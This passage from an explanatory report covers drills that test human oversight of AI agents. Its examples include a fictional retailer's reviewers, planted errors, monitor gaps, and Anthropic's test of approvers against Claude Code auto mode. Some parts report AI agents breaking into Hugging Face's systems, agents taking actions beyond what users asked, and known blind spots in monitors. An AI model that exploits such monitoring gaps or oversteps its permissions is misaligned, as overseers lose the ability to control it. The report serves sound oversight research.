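The supervisor's objection is hardest to resolve if the only options are to stop everything or nothing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. With similar controls, Larkfield's reviewer could cancel the customer's second parcel, end the current run, stop the reissue agent, or halt every agent. Cancelling one parcel at 23:30 would leave 14 wrong orders in place and another due two minutes later. Halting every agent would also stop address corrections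 unrelated to the fault. The group has to explain which option fits its evidence and check that the option exists.

### Adding a clock and a queue

Participants can easily make good decisions about the 23:20 warning when it is the only alert in front of them, but at the real desk three others would be ahead of it. Organisers can reproduce some of that pressure by printing alerts from the desk's records on cards, without customers' details, and handing them out at the recorded times. A participant plays the reviewer and spends five minutes on each card, the desk's average, before opening the next. A large clock shows the scenario time.

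If the reviewer takes the cards in order, they don't reach the warning until 23:35. By then the agent has sent 17 wrong orders and the customer has complained. The group now has to discuss questions it could otherwise have missed, such as whether anything marks the warning as urgent, whether the reviewer may take cards out of order, and who makes phone calls while the reviewer is busy.

Grance and colleagues recommend enough injects to keep people busy without overwhelming them. For an oversight exercise, the desk's usual load is a better guide, even if it overwhelms the reviewer. It makes sense to run the scenario first without the clock, pausing after each inject to find gaps in the rules, and then with the clock and cards. The second run covers less than an hour and a half of scenario time, so both can fit into an afternoon.

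Timing the exercise can also expose gaps in a rule that seems clear on paper. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during model development. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a useful model for Larkfield because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more debate.

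But Larkfield would have to decide when the 30 minutes begin, because two people could read the rule differently and each feel sure they had followed it. If the time starts when the warning arrives at 23:20, the agent stops at 23:50, after 25 wrong orders. If it starts when the reviewer opens the warning at 23:35, the agent stops at 00:05, after about 32.

Paging a security team also doesn't guarantee a response. According to Axios, OpenAI said its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A tabletop exercise can explore what the team would have done with that time.

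### Proof drills

In the Friday scenario, participants can say "we'd check the agent's records" without showing that the records exist. A proof drill requires them to produce the records. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a recurring exercise in which staff from several departments reconstruct one recent AI-influenced decision before a deadline. An independent reviewer must be able to follow the result from start to finish.

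Suppose an examiner picks a refund that Larkfield paid three weeks ago. The file would need four parts:

- a timestamped trail of the customer's complaint, the agent's proposal, any human edits and the payment;
- the model version, instructions and settings in force that day, with the approvals for any important changes to them;
- the information that shaped the proposal, such as the order history, and where it came from;
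- the person responsible for review and escalation, the checks that took place, and any changes that followed.

The examiner should choose the case, because staff would naturally pick one with tidy records. For some kinds of work, Bouzoukas suggests a starting point of 72 hours for producing the file, with the limit depending on the risk. Failure to produce it reveals a weakness that needs someone responsible for fixing it and another test, though it doesn't prove wrongdoing.

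The essay reports no trial, so it gives no evidence of how often companies would fail. The drill's scope is also narrow. Larkfield could produce a perfect file for a refund that its reviewer approved without reading, because a complete record of the approval is little evidence of the thought behind it. The drill would still help the monitoring desk. If engineers need two days to reconstruct one reissued order, the company can't reasonably expect a reviewer to find the same evidence before the van leaves.

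### Do tabletops improve the real response?

Tabletop exercises provide the strongest evidence when they uncover a failure. If nobody in a calm discussion can say who is allowed to stop the agent, they are unlikely to work it out during an incident at midnight. Discussion can also reveal wrong phone numbers, missing permissions and contradictory instructions, which may be easy to fix.

Success is harder to interpret because everyone at the table knows something has gone wrong, whereas the reviewer on a real Friday has to notice it among other alerts, most of which may be harmless. Saying "I'd stop it immediately" also takes less nerve than stopping it while the supervisor objects. Even a timed tabletop can't measure attention or real speed, which require a live drill. Grance and colleagues recommend holding the tabletop first so that participants get more from the later exercise. This order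 also keeps Larkfield from spending money on a live drill only to discover that its call list is out of date.

The AI exercises do not show whether taking part improves people's later performance. RAND designed its American runs to identify the questions, capabilities and plans that participants thought a crisis would require. CISA set out to explore information sharing and find weaknesses in response plans. Both are reasonable uses of a tabletop exercise, but neither involves comparing participants' later performance with that of people who did not take part. Debriefs can't answer the question either, because they depend heavily on participants' opinions, and a group may become more confident without becoming faster or more accurate.

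Larkfield could get better evidence by choosing half its monitoring reviewers at random for a tabletop and then giving all of them the same live drill. With only a few reviewers, a small difference between the two groups would not mean much. The comparison could also understate the tabletop's value, because if the tabletop led Larkfield to correct the phone numbers on its call list, the reviewers who had not attended would benefit too.

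## Live drills with planted errors

In a live drill, unlike a tabletop exercise, nobody tells the reviewer that anything has gone wrong. For example, a refund proposal for boots that Larkfield already refunded last week appears in the queue, and the reviewer either sends it back or approves it.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, turned this idea into a procedure for AI. They define over-reliance as trying to follow an AI system's advice on a problem one would solve better alone. In a reliance drill, organisers deliberately make the advice worse and record whether people still follow it. Companies run a similar test when they send fake scam emails to their own staff.

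### The reliance drill, step by step

Hunter and colleagues use the example of doctors who draft emails to patients with an AI assistant. The organisers first choose an error that is subtle enough for someone to miss and serious enough to matter. Where any mistake is unacceptable, as in medical advice, a small error will do. If speed also matters, organisers must judge how inaccurate a quick answer can be before the person would do better without it. If they can't set a threshold, they can plant errors of varying severity and see whether they are comfortable with the ones people miss.

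A language model can write the planted errors. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead the user about a breathless patient with an unusual heart sound. The patient had a hole between the heart's upper chambers, but the model gave a narrowed valve as the diagnosis, with a short, plausible explanation.

Organisers next assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work shows most accurately how people behave, but a planted error could go uncaught and do harm. Organisers should be more cautious when time is short, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or few safeguards would catch an error the reviewer misses. The email case is fairly safe, because most messages aren't urgent and the hospital can block sending during the drill.

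The drill might alter one email in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send an altered email, the organisers record possible over-reliance. They then make sure that nobody acted on the false advice. Later, they check whether the drills have made staff anxious or too distrustful of the AI, and whether any staff have switched to unmonitored AI tools to escape the drills.

The last step is to correct over-reliance, starting gently. A doctor who misses an error gets a warning, and one who keeps missing them might take a course. If many doctors miss them, the organisation may need to add safeguards or, in extreme cases, remove the AI.

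A missed error doesn't prove over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, because the reviewer might have missed it without the AI too. Larkfield could check by giving some reviewers the same complaint about the boots without the agent's proposal. If nine in ten refuse the refund when they work alone, but only six in ten reject it when the agent proposes it, the proposal is probably swaying them. If hardly anyone refuses it in either case, Larkfield should look at what the screen shows.

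### Few trials so far

The 2024 paper made a proposal but did not test it. Its appendix outlines a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, and another would have AI advice. A third would have the same advice, plus one or two unscored questions with deliberately wrong advice, followed by feedback. Comparing the groups would show whether such a brief drill reduces over-reliance or makes people so suspicious that they reject good advice.

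Researchers have since planted errors in experiments with people who use AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a study of AI-assisted writing in which three of five projects contained planted errors. With two clean projects, the researchers could count unnecessary corrections as well as missed errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. These studies are closer to an oversight drill than the airport research is, but the researchers set the tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that research on oversight in real settings is only beginning.

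AI companies have tested their automated monitors more than the people who receive the monitors' warnings. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that their own organisation, Apollo Research, planted failures in real agent records to see what monitoring tools at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. They found no comparable public test of the human reviewers. Anthropic had said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

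Reid and colleagues recommend putting invented failures, known bad outputs, or replays of near misses into the approval queue and measuring whether reviewers catch them. Such guidance goes further than the evidence supports. Airport security is the best source of information on how these drills work after years of daily use.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Since at least 2005, airports have used a system called threat image projection to add fictional threats to X-rays of real bags. The threats come from a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs.

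A screener who suspects a banned object presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it, in case the bag also contains something real. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If a screener misses a fictional object, the system displays a message about the miss after a set time, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

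Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that 728 screeners at one European airport responded to about 1.2 million fictional objects in four years. The target was to add a fictional object to 2.9 per cent of bags. The system used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every object from four angles. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Agence Europe reported that EU rules in force from February 2008 required regular updates of the library, and that the European Commission wanted both a minimum and a maximum share of bags with fictional objects.

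EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold in these drills, and Buser and colleagues note that some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The drills are also meant to keep officers "focused and attentive", according to the US Transportation Security Administration's web page *Threat Image Projection*.

American medical laboratories undergo a similar test. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these laboratories must process samples whose known results are hidden from staff, alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

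### Planted errors that look fake

Planted errors work only if they resemble real ones, and airports have found this resemblance difficult to achieve. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate a sample of 600 projected images from their own airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image.

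The screeners judged 34 per cent of the images unrealistic. They saw technical flaws in 24 per cent, for example a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed belongings. They found the scenario implausible in 26 per cent, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. Some images had both problems. Only 8 per cent of the fictional objects inside bags looked unrealistic, compared with 65 per cent of those among loose items in a tray.

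The 34 per cent may overstate how often screeners notice flaws at work, because these screeners had just spent an hour learning about them. When the first question asked only whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for 14 per cent of images. But screeners rarely see real bombs, so they may not know when a fictional bomb looks wrong.

Planted errors that look fake inflate the catch rate. Suppose Larkfield plants 100 errors and 34 look fake. If reviewers catch all 34 of those and 70 per cent of the other 66, the measured catch rate will be 80 per cent, although they catch only 70 per cent of realistic errors. Fakes can also teach people to look for the wrong thing. A screener may start looking for floating guns, and a Larkfield reviewer may notice that every planted refund is for a round sum, arrives exactly on the hour and comes from a customer with no previous orders.

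Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest combining images of weapons and bags in advance, so that staff can check each complete image before using it. This works only where the screener can't see that the real bag is different. Larkfield's approval desk meets that condition because its reviewers never see the customer or the boots. Organisers could take a real mistake from last year, change the names and dates on every screen, and mix it with genuine bad refunds. If a colleague who isn't taking part can easily pick out the planted case, it needs more work.

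Even so, organisers shouldn't plant errors only where they look most natural. Riz à Porta and colleagues would keep some fictional weapons in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking there. For the same reason, Larkfield should plant some errors among small, routine refunds.

### Choosing when, where and how often

If Larkfield announces a drill in advance, it will measure how reviewers work when they expect one. Unannounced drills are more realistic, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted-error tests probably still overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the system monitored them. Larkfield could similarly tell reviewers in writing that some proposals will be planted, without saying which ones or when.

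A copy of the system is safer than the live one, but reviewers who know that no money is at stake may work differently. The approval desk can use the live system, because each proposal waits for a decision and organisers have a chance to block the payment. At the monitoring desk, the agent would have to send real parcels to make a live fault convincing, and a reviewer who caught the fault and pressed stop would also halt the agent's genuine work. Organisers shouldn't disconnect the stop button to avoid this, since a real fault could occur during the drill. Larkfield could plant a warning about an invented order on the live desk to see whether the reviewer investigates, and use a copy of the system to rehearse stopping the agent.

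Organisers must also decide whether to run the planted error through any automated checks first. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, of which people review about 50. If people picked those 50 at random, a planted error among the flagged transcripts would have a one in 2,000 chance of being reviewed. To test the monitors and the people together, Pistillo and colleagues propose counting the planted flaws that get past both.

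How often to plant errors depends on how much distortion the organisers can accept. The table assumes that each Larkfield reviewer still handles 200 proposals a day, that planted errors replace ordinary proposals, and that 1 per cent of the ordinary ones are wrong.

| Share of proposals with a planted error | Planted errors per reviewer | Total share of bad proposals |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000, as in the doctors' emails | 1 a week | 1.1% |
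| 1 in 100 | 2 a day | 2.0% |
| 2.9 in 100, as at the European airport | about 6 a day | 3.9% |
| 1 in 6, as in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues | about 33 a day | 17.5% |

At the airport's rate, Larkfield would collect results quickly, but its reviewers would see nearly four times as many bad proposals as usual. Either of the two lower rates would distort the work less, but Larkfield would have to pool results across the desk or wait months for them.

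Planted errors should range from easy to hard. A refund larger than the original order is easy to spot. A duplicate under the same order number is harder, and a duplicate under a new number with a reworded complaint is harder still. Organisers should first test each one on an experienced colleague who has plenty of time and the same screens as the reviewer. If the colleague can't find the error, it is a poor test of the reviewer. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of unhurried review for cases taken from past activity, so that organisers can compare the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

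Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that planted errors only measure how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that organisers plant. They advise planting errors in cases that someone has checked for other mistakes. Without that check, a reviewer might reject a refund because of a real mistake elsewhere in the file, and the drill would count the planted error as caught.

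### Making sure an approved error does nothing

Some reviewers will approve planted errors, so organisers need to make approval harmless. Hunter and colleagues suggest blocking all emails during their drill. If Larkfield blocked all refunds, it would delay payments to real customers, so it needs a block that applies only to planted proposals. It could use several safeguards:

- The payment system keeps a list of planted proposals, hidden from reviewers, and refuses to pay them.
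- The proposals use invented customers and bank accounts that Larkfield controls, so if the block fails, the money stays in the company. Larkfield needs several such accounts, or reviewers will learn to recognise the number.
- An approval sends no email to a customer, changes no stock records and adds nothing to the accounts.
- Decisions on planted proposals stay out of any data that Larkfield uses to improve the agent or its fraud filter.
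- Before the drill, an organiser approves a planted proposal to check that the block works. At the end of each day, someone accounts for every planted proposal and removes any that are still open.

If organisers alter a genuine proposal instead of inventing one, a real customer is still waiting for the money, so the original has to go back into the queue after the drill, just as an airport screener looks at the real bag again.

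### Work too dangerous for live errors

In some jobs, no block is reliable enough for live drills. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator could be catastrophic, so they would run these drills only in a training environment. They say the same about military staff who use AI to spot hostile activity, and suggest long sessions that reproduce the strain of keeping watch. A simulation loses some realism because the operators know the threat isn't real.

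Civil nuclear power relies on similar training. Gan and Gan report that American reactor operators must practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where needed. These exercises test reactor operation, not oversight of AI, but they show that a regulator can require regular practice without putting faults into a working plant.

Hospitals are a mixed case, because a doctor can move from a routine email to an emergency within minutes. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager secretly time the drills to avoid emergencies, or that some doctors be allowed to suspend them. Larkfield could let its monitoring reviewer pause planted warnings whenever a real incident begins. It should record each pause so it can tell whether someone is using pauses to avoid being tested.

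Before planting an error in a live system, organisers can ask what would happen if the block failed and nobody noticed for an hour. At Larkfield's approval desk, the company would lose the price of some boots, or nothing if the money went to its own account. If a patient could receive the wrong drug, the drill belongs in a simulator.

### Deceiving staff

Some people object that planting errors deceives staff. Larkfield can answer part of this objection by telling reviewers before the drills start that some proposals will be fake, though not which ones. It could also explain who sees the results and what happens after a miss.

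Even with prior notice, people may feel anxious at work because any item might be a trick. Hunter and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring morale and mental health, and holding a debrief after each drill to explain its purpose. These precautions are sensible, but the paper gives no evidence that they prevent anxiety.

Evidence from airports is more encouraging. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners said that threat image projection made their work more engaging. Detection was also better at airports that had adopted it than at those that had not. But screeners almost never find a real bomb, so a fictional one may make their work less monotonous. Larkfield's reviewers already find a couple of bad refunds a day, so they might find planted ones less interesting.

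Penalties could easily damage trust. If a missed error costs reviewers part of their bonus, they have good reason to warn each other about planted proposals or reject anything slightly unusual. Customers with genuine complaints would then wait longer for their refunds. Starting with a private warning, as Hunter and colleagues suggest, gives reviewers less reason to game the drills.

Larkfield also owes its reviewers an accurate picture of the agent. If Larkfield never reveals which errors it planted, they will blame the agent for mistakes it didn't make and may become too suspicious of its good proposals. Telling them immediately would prevent this but would remind them that a drill is under way. As a compromise, Larkfield could reveal the planted errors at the end of each measurement period, on a date promised in advance.

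### How planted errors change what reviewers notice

The letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues help explain why planted errors mainly improve detection of real errors that look like them. In all four, the researchers measured performance only on the ordinary displays.

In the first experiment, the search for a rare T among Ls, about half of the 102 students saw the 50 extra displays in a single block halfway through instead of scattered among the ordinary ones. Only half of the displays in that block contained a T. Both arrangements raised the catch rate by a similar amount, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. The students also took longer to decide that a display contained no T, about 3.0 seconds on average instead of 2.8.

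The second experiment tested whether the benefit would spread to a different target. 160 students looked for either a T among Ls or an O among Qs. When every planted target was a T, for example, students became better at finding Ts in the ordinary displays but no better at finding Os. When the researchers planted some of each, students improved at both, and the benefit for each letter generally grew with its share of the planted targets.

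In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Four fifths of the planted targets were of one kind and one fifth of the other. Planting targets raised the overall catch rate from 68 to 76 per cent. The students looked first at letters that resembled the more common planted target, such as Qs when most planted targets were Os. They did not inspect reliably more letters before giving up. Fewer misses came from never looking at the target, but the students were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

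The fourth experiment, with 81 students, compared planted targets with and without feedback. The catch rate for the commonly planted target rose from 71 to 79 per cent overall, and it rose even among students who received no feedback. The rise from 67 to 70 per cent for the less common target could have been chance. Students in the feedback group found more targets overall, but their advantage was not reliably larger in the part of the experiment with planted targets, so feedback may not have caused it. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because a planted target that nobody notices can't make targets seem more common.

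These results may not fully apply to refunds. A T has a fixed shape, while a fraudulent complaint can take many forms. The experimenters also planted targets in a sixth to a quarter of all displays, far more often than airports do. But the same thing could plausibly happen at Larkfield if most planted errors are duplicates, because reviewers may learn to check the refund history first and pay less attention to the bank account.

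Larkfield should therefore plant several kinds of error and report a separate catch rate for each. It could also wait months before planting one serious kind for the first time. In the second experiment, planting one target did not improve detection of the other, so the held-back kind should give a better idea of how reviewers handle a fault that the drills haven't taught them to expect.

If Larkfield plants errors all year, the extra alertness they cause becomes part of its normal oversight, and the results describe how the desk really operates. If it stops after two weeks, its reviewers may go back to missing more errors.

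## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

After a live drill, Larkfield will know its reviewers' catch rate, but this figure means little without their false-alarm rate. A reviewer who refuses 60% of refunds at random, without reading them, will catch about 60% of the bad ones.

### A month at the approval desk

Suppose Larkfield tests one reviewer, Ruth, for 25 working days. She reviews 200 proposals a day, or 5,000 in total, and 100 of the 5,000 contain a planted error. She rejects 62 of those 100, so her catch rate is 62 per cent.

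Ruth's false-alarm rate is harder to measure, because nobody knows in advance which of the other 4,900 proposals are sound. She refused 177 of them. An experienced colleague rechecked those without time pressure and found that 31 were bad and 146 were sound. Larkfield's audit suggests that about 1 per cent of ordinary proposals are bad, which leaves about 4,850 sound ones. Ruth refused 146 of these, a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent.

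The recheck also gives a rough idea of whether the planted errors were realistic. The ordinary proposals should have included about 49 bad ones, and Ruth caught 31, which is close to her rate for planted errors. If she had caught only 15, the planted errors would probably have been too easy, although the audit's 1 per cent is uncertain.

When bad refunds are rare, a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent can make most refusals wrong. On an ordinary day without a drill, Ruth sees about two bad proposals and 198 sound ones. At these rates she would refuse one of the bad proposals, occasionally both, and about six of the sound ones. Roughly five in six of her refusals would therefore go against a customer with a genuine complaint.

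The catch rate is only an estimate, because another 100 planted errors would give a slightly different result. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend the Wilson interval for reporting rates of this kind. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of how well people use AI, but the formulas they give are standard. The interval runs between the two values of:

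(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 62 catches out of 100, the interval is about 52 to 71 per cent. The interval for Ruth's false-alarm rate is narrower, at 2.6 to 3.5 per cent, because she judged thousands of sound proposals. If her catch rate rose to 68 per cent the next month, Larkfield would have little reason to think she had improved.

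The interval accounts only for random variation. The planted errors tripled the share of bad proposals in Ruth's queue, from 1 per cent to about 3, so she may catch a smaller fraction of them when no drill is running.

### Separating ability from readiness to object

Signal detection theory uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to separate a reviewer's ability to recognise bad items from their readiness to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task.

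The theory assumes every proposal makes Ruth suspicious to some degree. Bad proposals make her more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look odd and some bad ones look ordinary. She refuses a proposal if her suspicion passes a certain level. In the simplest version, her suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of proposal, and both curves have the same spread.

Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which Ruth starts to refuse, measured from the midpoint between the centres:

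d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For Ruth, z(0.62) is 0.31 and z(0.03) is −1.88, which makes d′ about 2.2 and c about 0.8. A d′ of 0 would mean she couldn't tell bad proposals from sound ones. Her positive c means she leans towards approving, while a negative c would indicate a lean towards refusing.

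Three invented colleagues show why Larkfield needs both measures:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ruth | 62% | 3% | 2.19 | 0.79 |
| Colin | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Ines | 86% | 14% | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Martin | 62% | 62% | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Colin catches more bad refunds than Ruth, but he is worse at telling them from sound ones and refuses a quarter of his honest customers. Ines has almost the same ability as Ruth but objects on weaker evidence. Martin catches the same share of bad refunds as Ruth but shows no ability to tell them from sound ones.

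The two measures also help explain a change over time. Suppose Ruth's catch rate falls to 45 per cent in September. If her false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 1.2 per cent, her d′ is 2.13, almost the same as before. She can still recognise bad refunds but has become less willing to object, the pattern Caruso and colleagues found when targets were rare. If her false-alarm rate is still 3 per cent, her d′ has fallen to 1.76, so she has become worse at recognising bad refunds.

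How ready Ruth should be to object depends on how common bad refunds are and what each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which becomes simpler if only mistakes carry a cost:

β = (share of sound items ÷ share of bad items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The best value of c is then ln(β)/d′. In ordinary work, 99 per cent of Larkfield's proposals are sound. If missing a bad refund costs ten times as much as refusing a sound one, β is 9.9 and the best c for Ruth is about 1.05. She would then catch 52 per cent of bad refunds and refuse 1.6 per cent of sound ones. If a miss costs about 100 times as much, the best c is close to 0, and she should catch 86 per cent of bad refunds and refuse 14 per cent of sound ones. Larkfield could therefore lose money by raising her catch rate when the refunds are small.

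Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors to measure false alarms as well as catches. At Larkfield, these could be valid refunds that look odd, such as two claims from a customer who really did receive two broken lamps. Organisers should report the results for these refunds separately, because reviewers will probably refuse them more often than ordinary valid proposals.

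Small drills need a correction. If Ruth catches all five of her planted errors, z(1) is infinite and so is d′. The usual correction adds half a catch and one planted error, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent, and adjusts the false alarms in the same way. This makes d′ finite, but five errors are still too few for a good test. By the Wilson formula, a perfect score on five is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 57 per cent.

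Organisers must also decide how to score a reviewer who neither approves nor refuses. Phishing research has dealt with the same problem. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) built a 40-email test that measured both missed phishing and misjudged genuine emails, and let people seek further information instead of keeping or binning a message. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, people rated 40 emails on a four-point scale, and a phishing email counted as caught if they called it "possibly suspicious". Larkfield could count a flawed proposal as caught if Ruth sends it to her supervisor. It would then have to count sound proposals she sends up as false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who sent up everything would get a perfect score.

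These measures work only if someone knows the right answer. A duplicate refund is wrong by any standard, but Langer and colleagues, in their paper on compliance testing, point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. In a drill for a hiring system, it would be much easier to plant a candidate whose qualifications the AI has misread than a ranking that every expert agrees is unfair.

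Reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, confidence stayed flat across coding tasks, while how well people detected defects varied substantially. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in the agent's record of its steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

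### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with people.

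A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from these numbers:

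| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check after auto mode. They refused about 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. People might do better if they saw only the few prompts that an automated check couldn't settle, but this experiment did not test this.

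Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation is a likely explanation for the testers' decline. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the early and late positions at random, and people who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

There were enough testers to keep the uncertainty from chance small, with a 95 per cent interval of about 12 to 16 per cent around the 13.6 per cent figure. The design raises larger questions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk, and may have been less careful. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The size of each effect is unknown.

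Planting one dangerous command per person was a good way to measure the group, because it hardly changed how common such commands were and the testers had little chance to learn to expect them. But the experiment can't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones, because each person's score is either 0 or 100 per cent.

Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their d′. In everyday use, people reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which would mean a weak ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones and a strong tendency to approve. The everyday figure is only a rough substitute, because it comes from different people and includes some justified refusals. If the testers instead refused 13.6 per cent of safe commands, the same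 rate as for dangerous ones, their d′ was 0. The missing rate would help explain why they approved dangerous commands, but whatever it was, they let 86 per cent of those commands through.

Anthropic was also deciding whether to drop the prompts. A week later, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, and it says business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code proposals. It hasn't published the list of commands, so outsiders can't judge whether the selection favoured a check designed to block that kind of action. A company with this much interest in the result should publish enough for others to repeat the test.

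Anthropic's other evidence comes from real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. The difference is consistent with the earlier evidence, but users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe. He also notes that auto mode allowed 11 per cent of dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

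Anthropic reported that the automated check in auto mode missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of safe ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, then tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. It found a significantly higher miss rate, largely because the check didn't monitor edits to files.

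Reviewers can catch much more than 13.6 per cent of errors in other conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve or refuse each action let 96 of 238 overreaching actions through, catching about 60 per cent. An automated reviewer in the same study blocked about 54 per cent. Participants still completed most of the actions the task required, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

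Yan's task was probably easier because more than a third of the actions were bad and participants had judged example actions before they began. The people and the faults also differed from Anthropic's, so the gap between 14 and 60 per cent doesn't measure the effect of prevalence alone. Given that gap, Larkfield shouldn't use either figure as an estimate for its own desk.

### How many planted errors it takes to judge one person

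Suppose Ruth catches 62 of her 100 planted errors and Ines catches 70 of hers. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points in Ruth's favour to 21 in Ines's, so Larkfield can't tell who is better. If each reviewer had 390 planted errors and her catch rate stayed the same, Larkfield could be fairly confident that Ines is better.

The best evidence on judging individual reviewers comes from airport security. Buser and colleagues used records of 1.2 million fictional threats to test how consistent each screener's score was. Within each six-month period, they paired each screener's consecutive threats, randomly split each pair between two sets, and calculated a catch rate for each set. They checked whether the same screeners did well on both sets, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times to average out chance differences between splits.

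The resulting reliability figure is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is due to chance, to 1, when none is. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average catch rate was below 90 per cent. This is good enough for comparing groups or for a first indication. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

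The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the present reliability, k is how many times longer the new test is, and r₂ is the new reliability. It matched the airport's records closely. Solving it for k gives:

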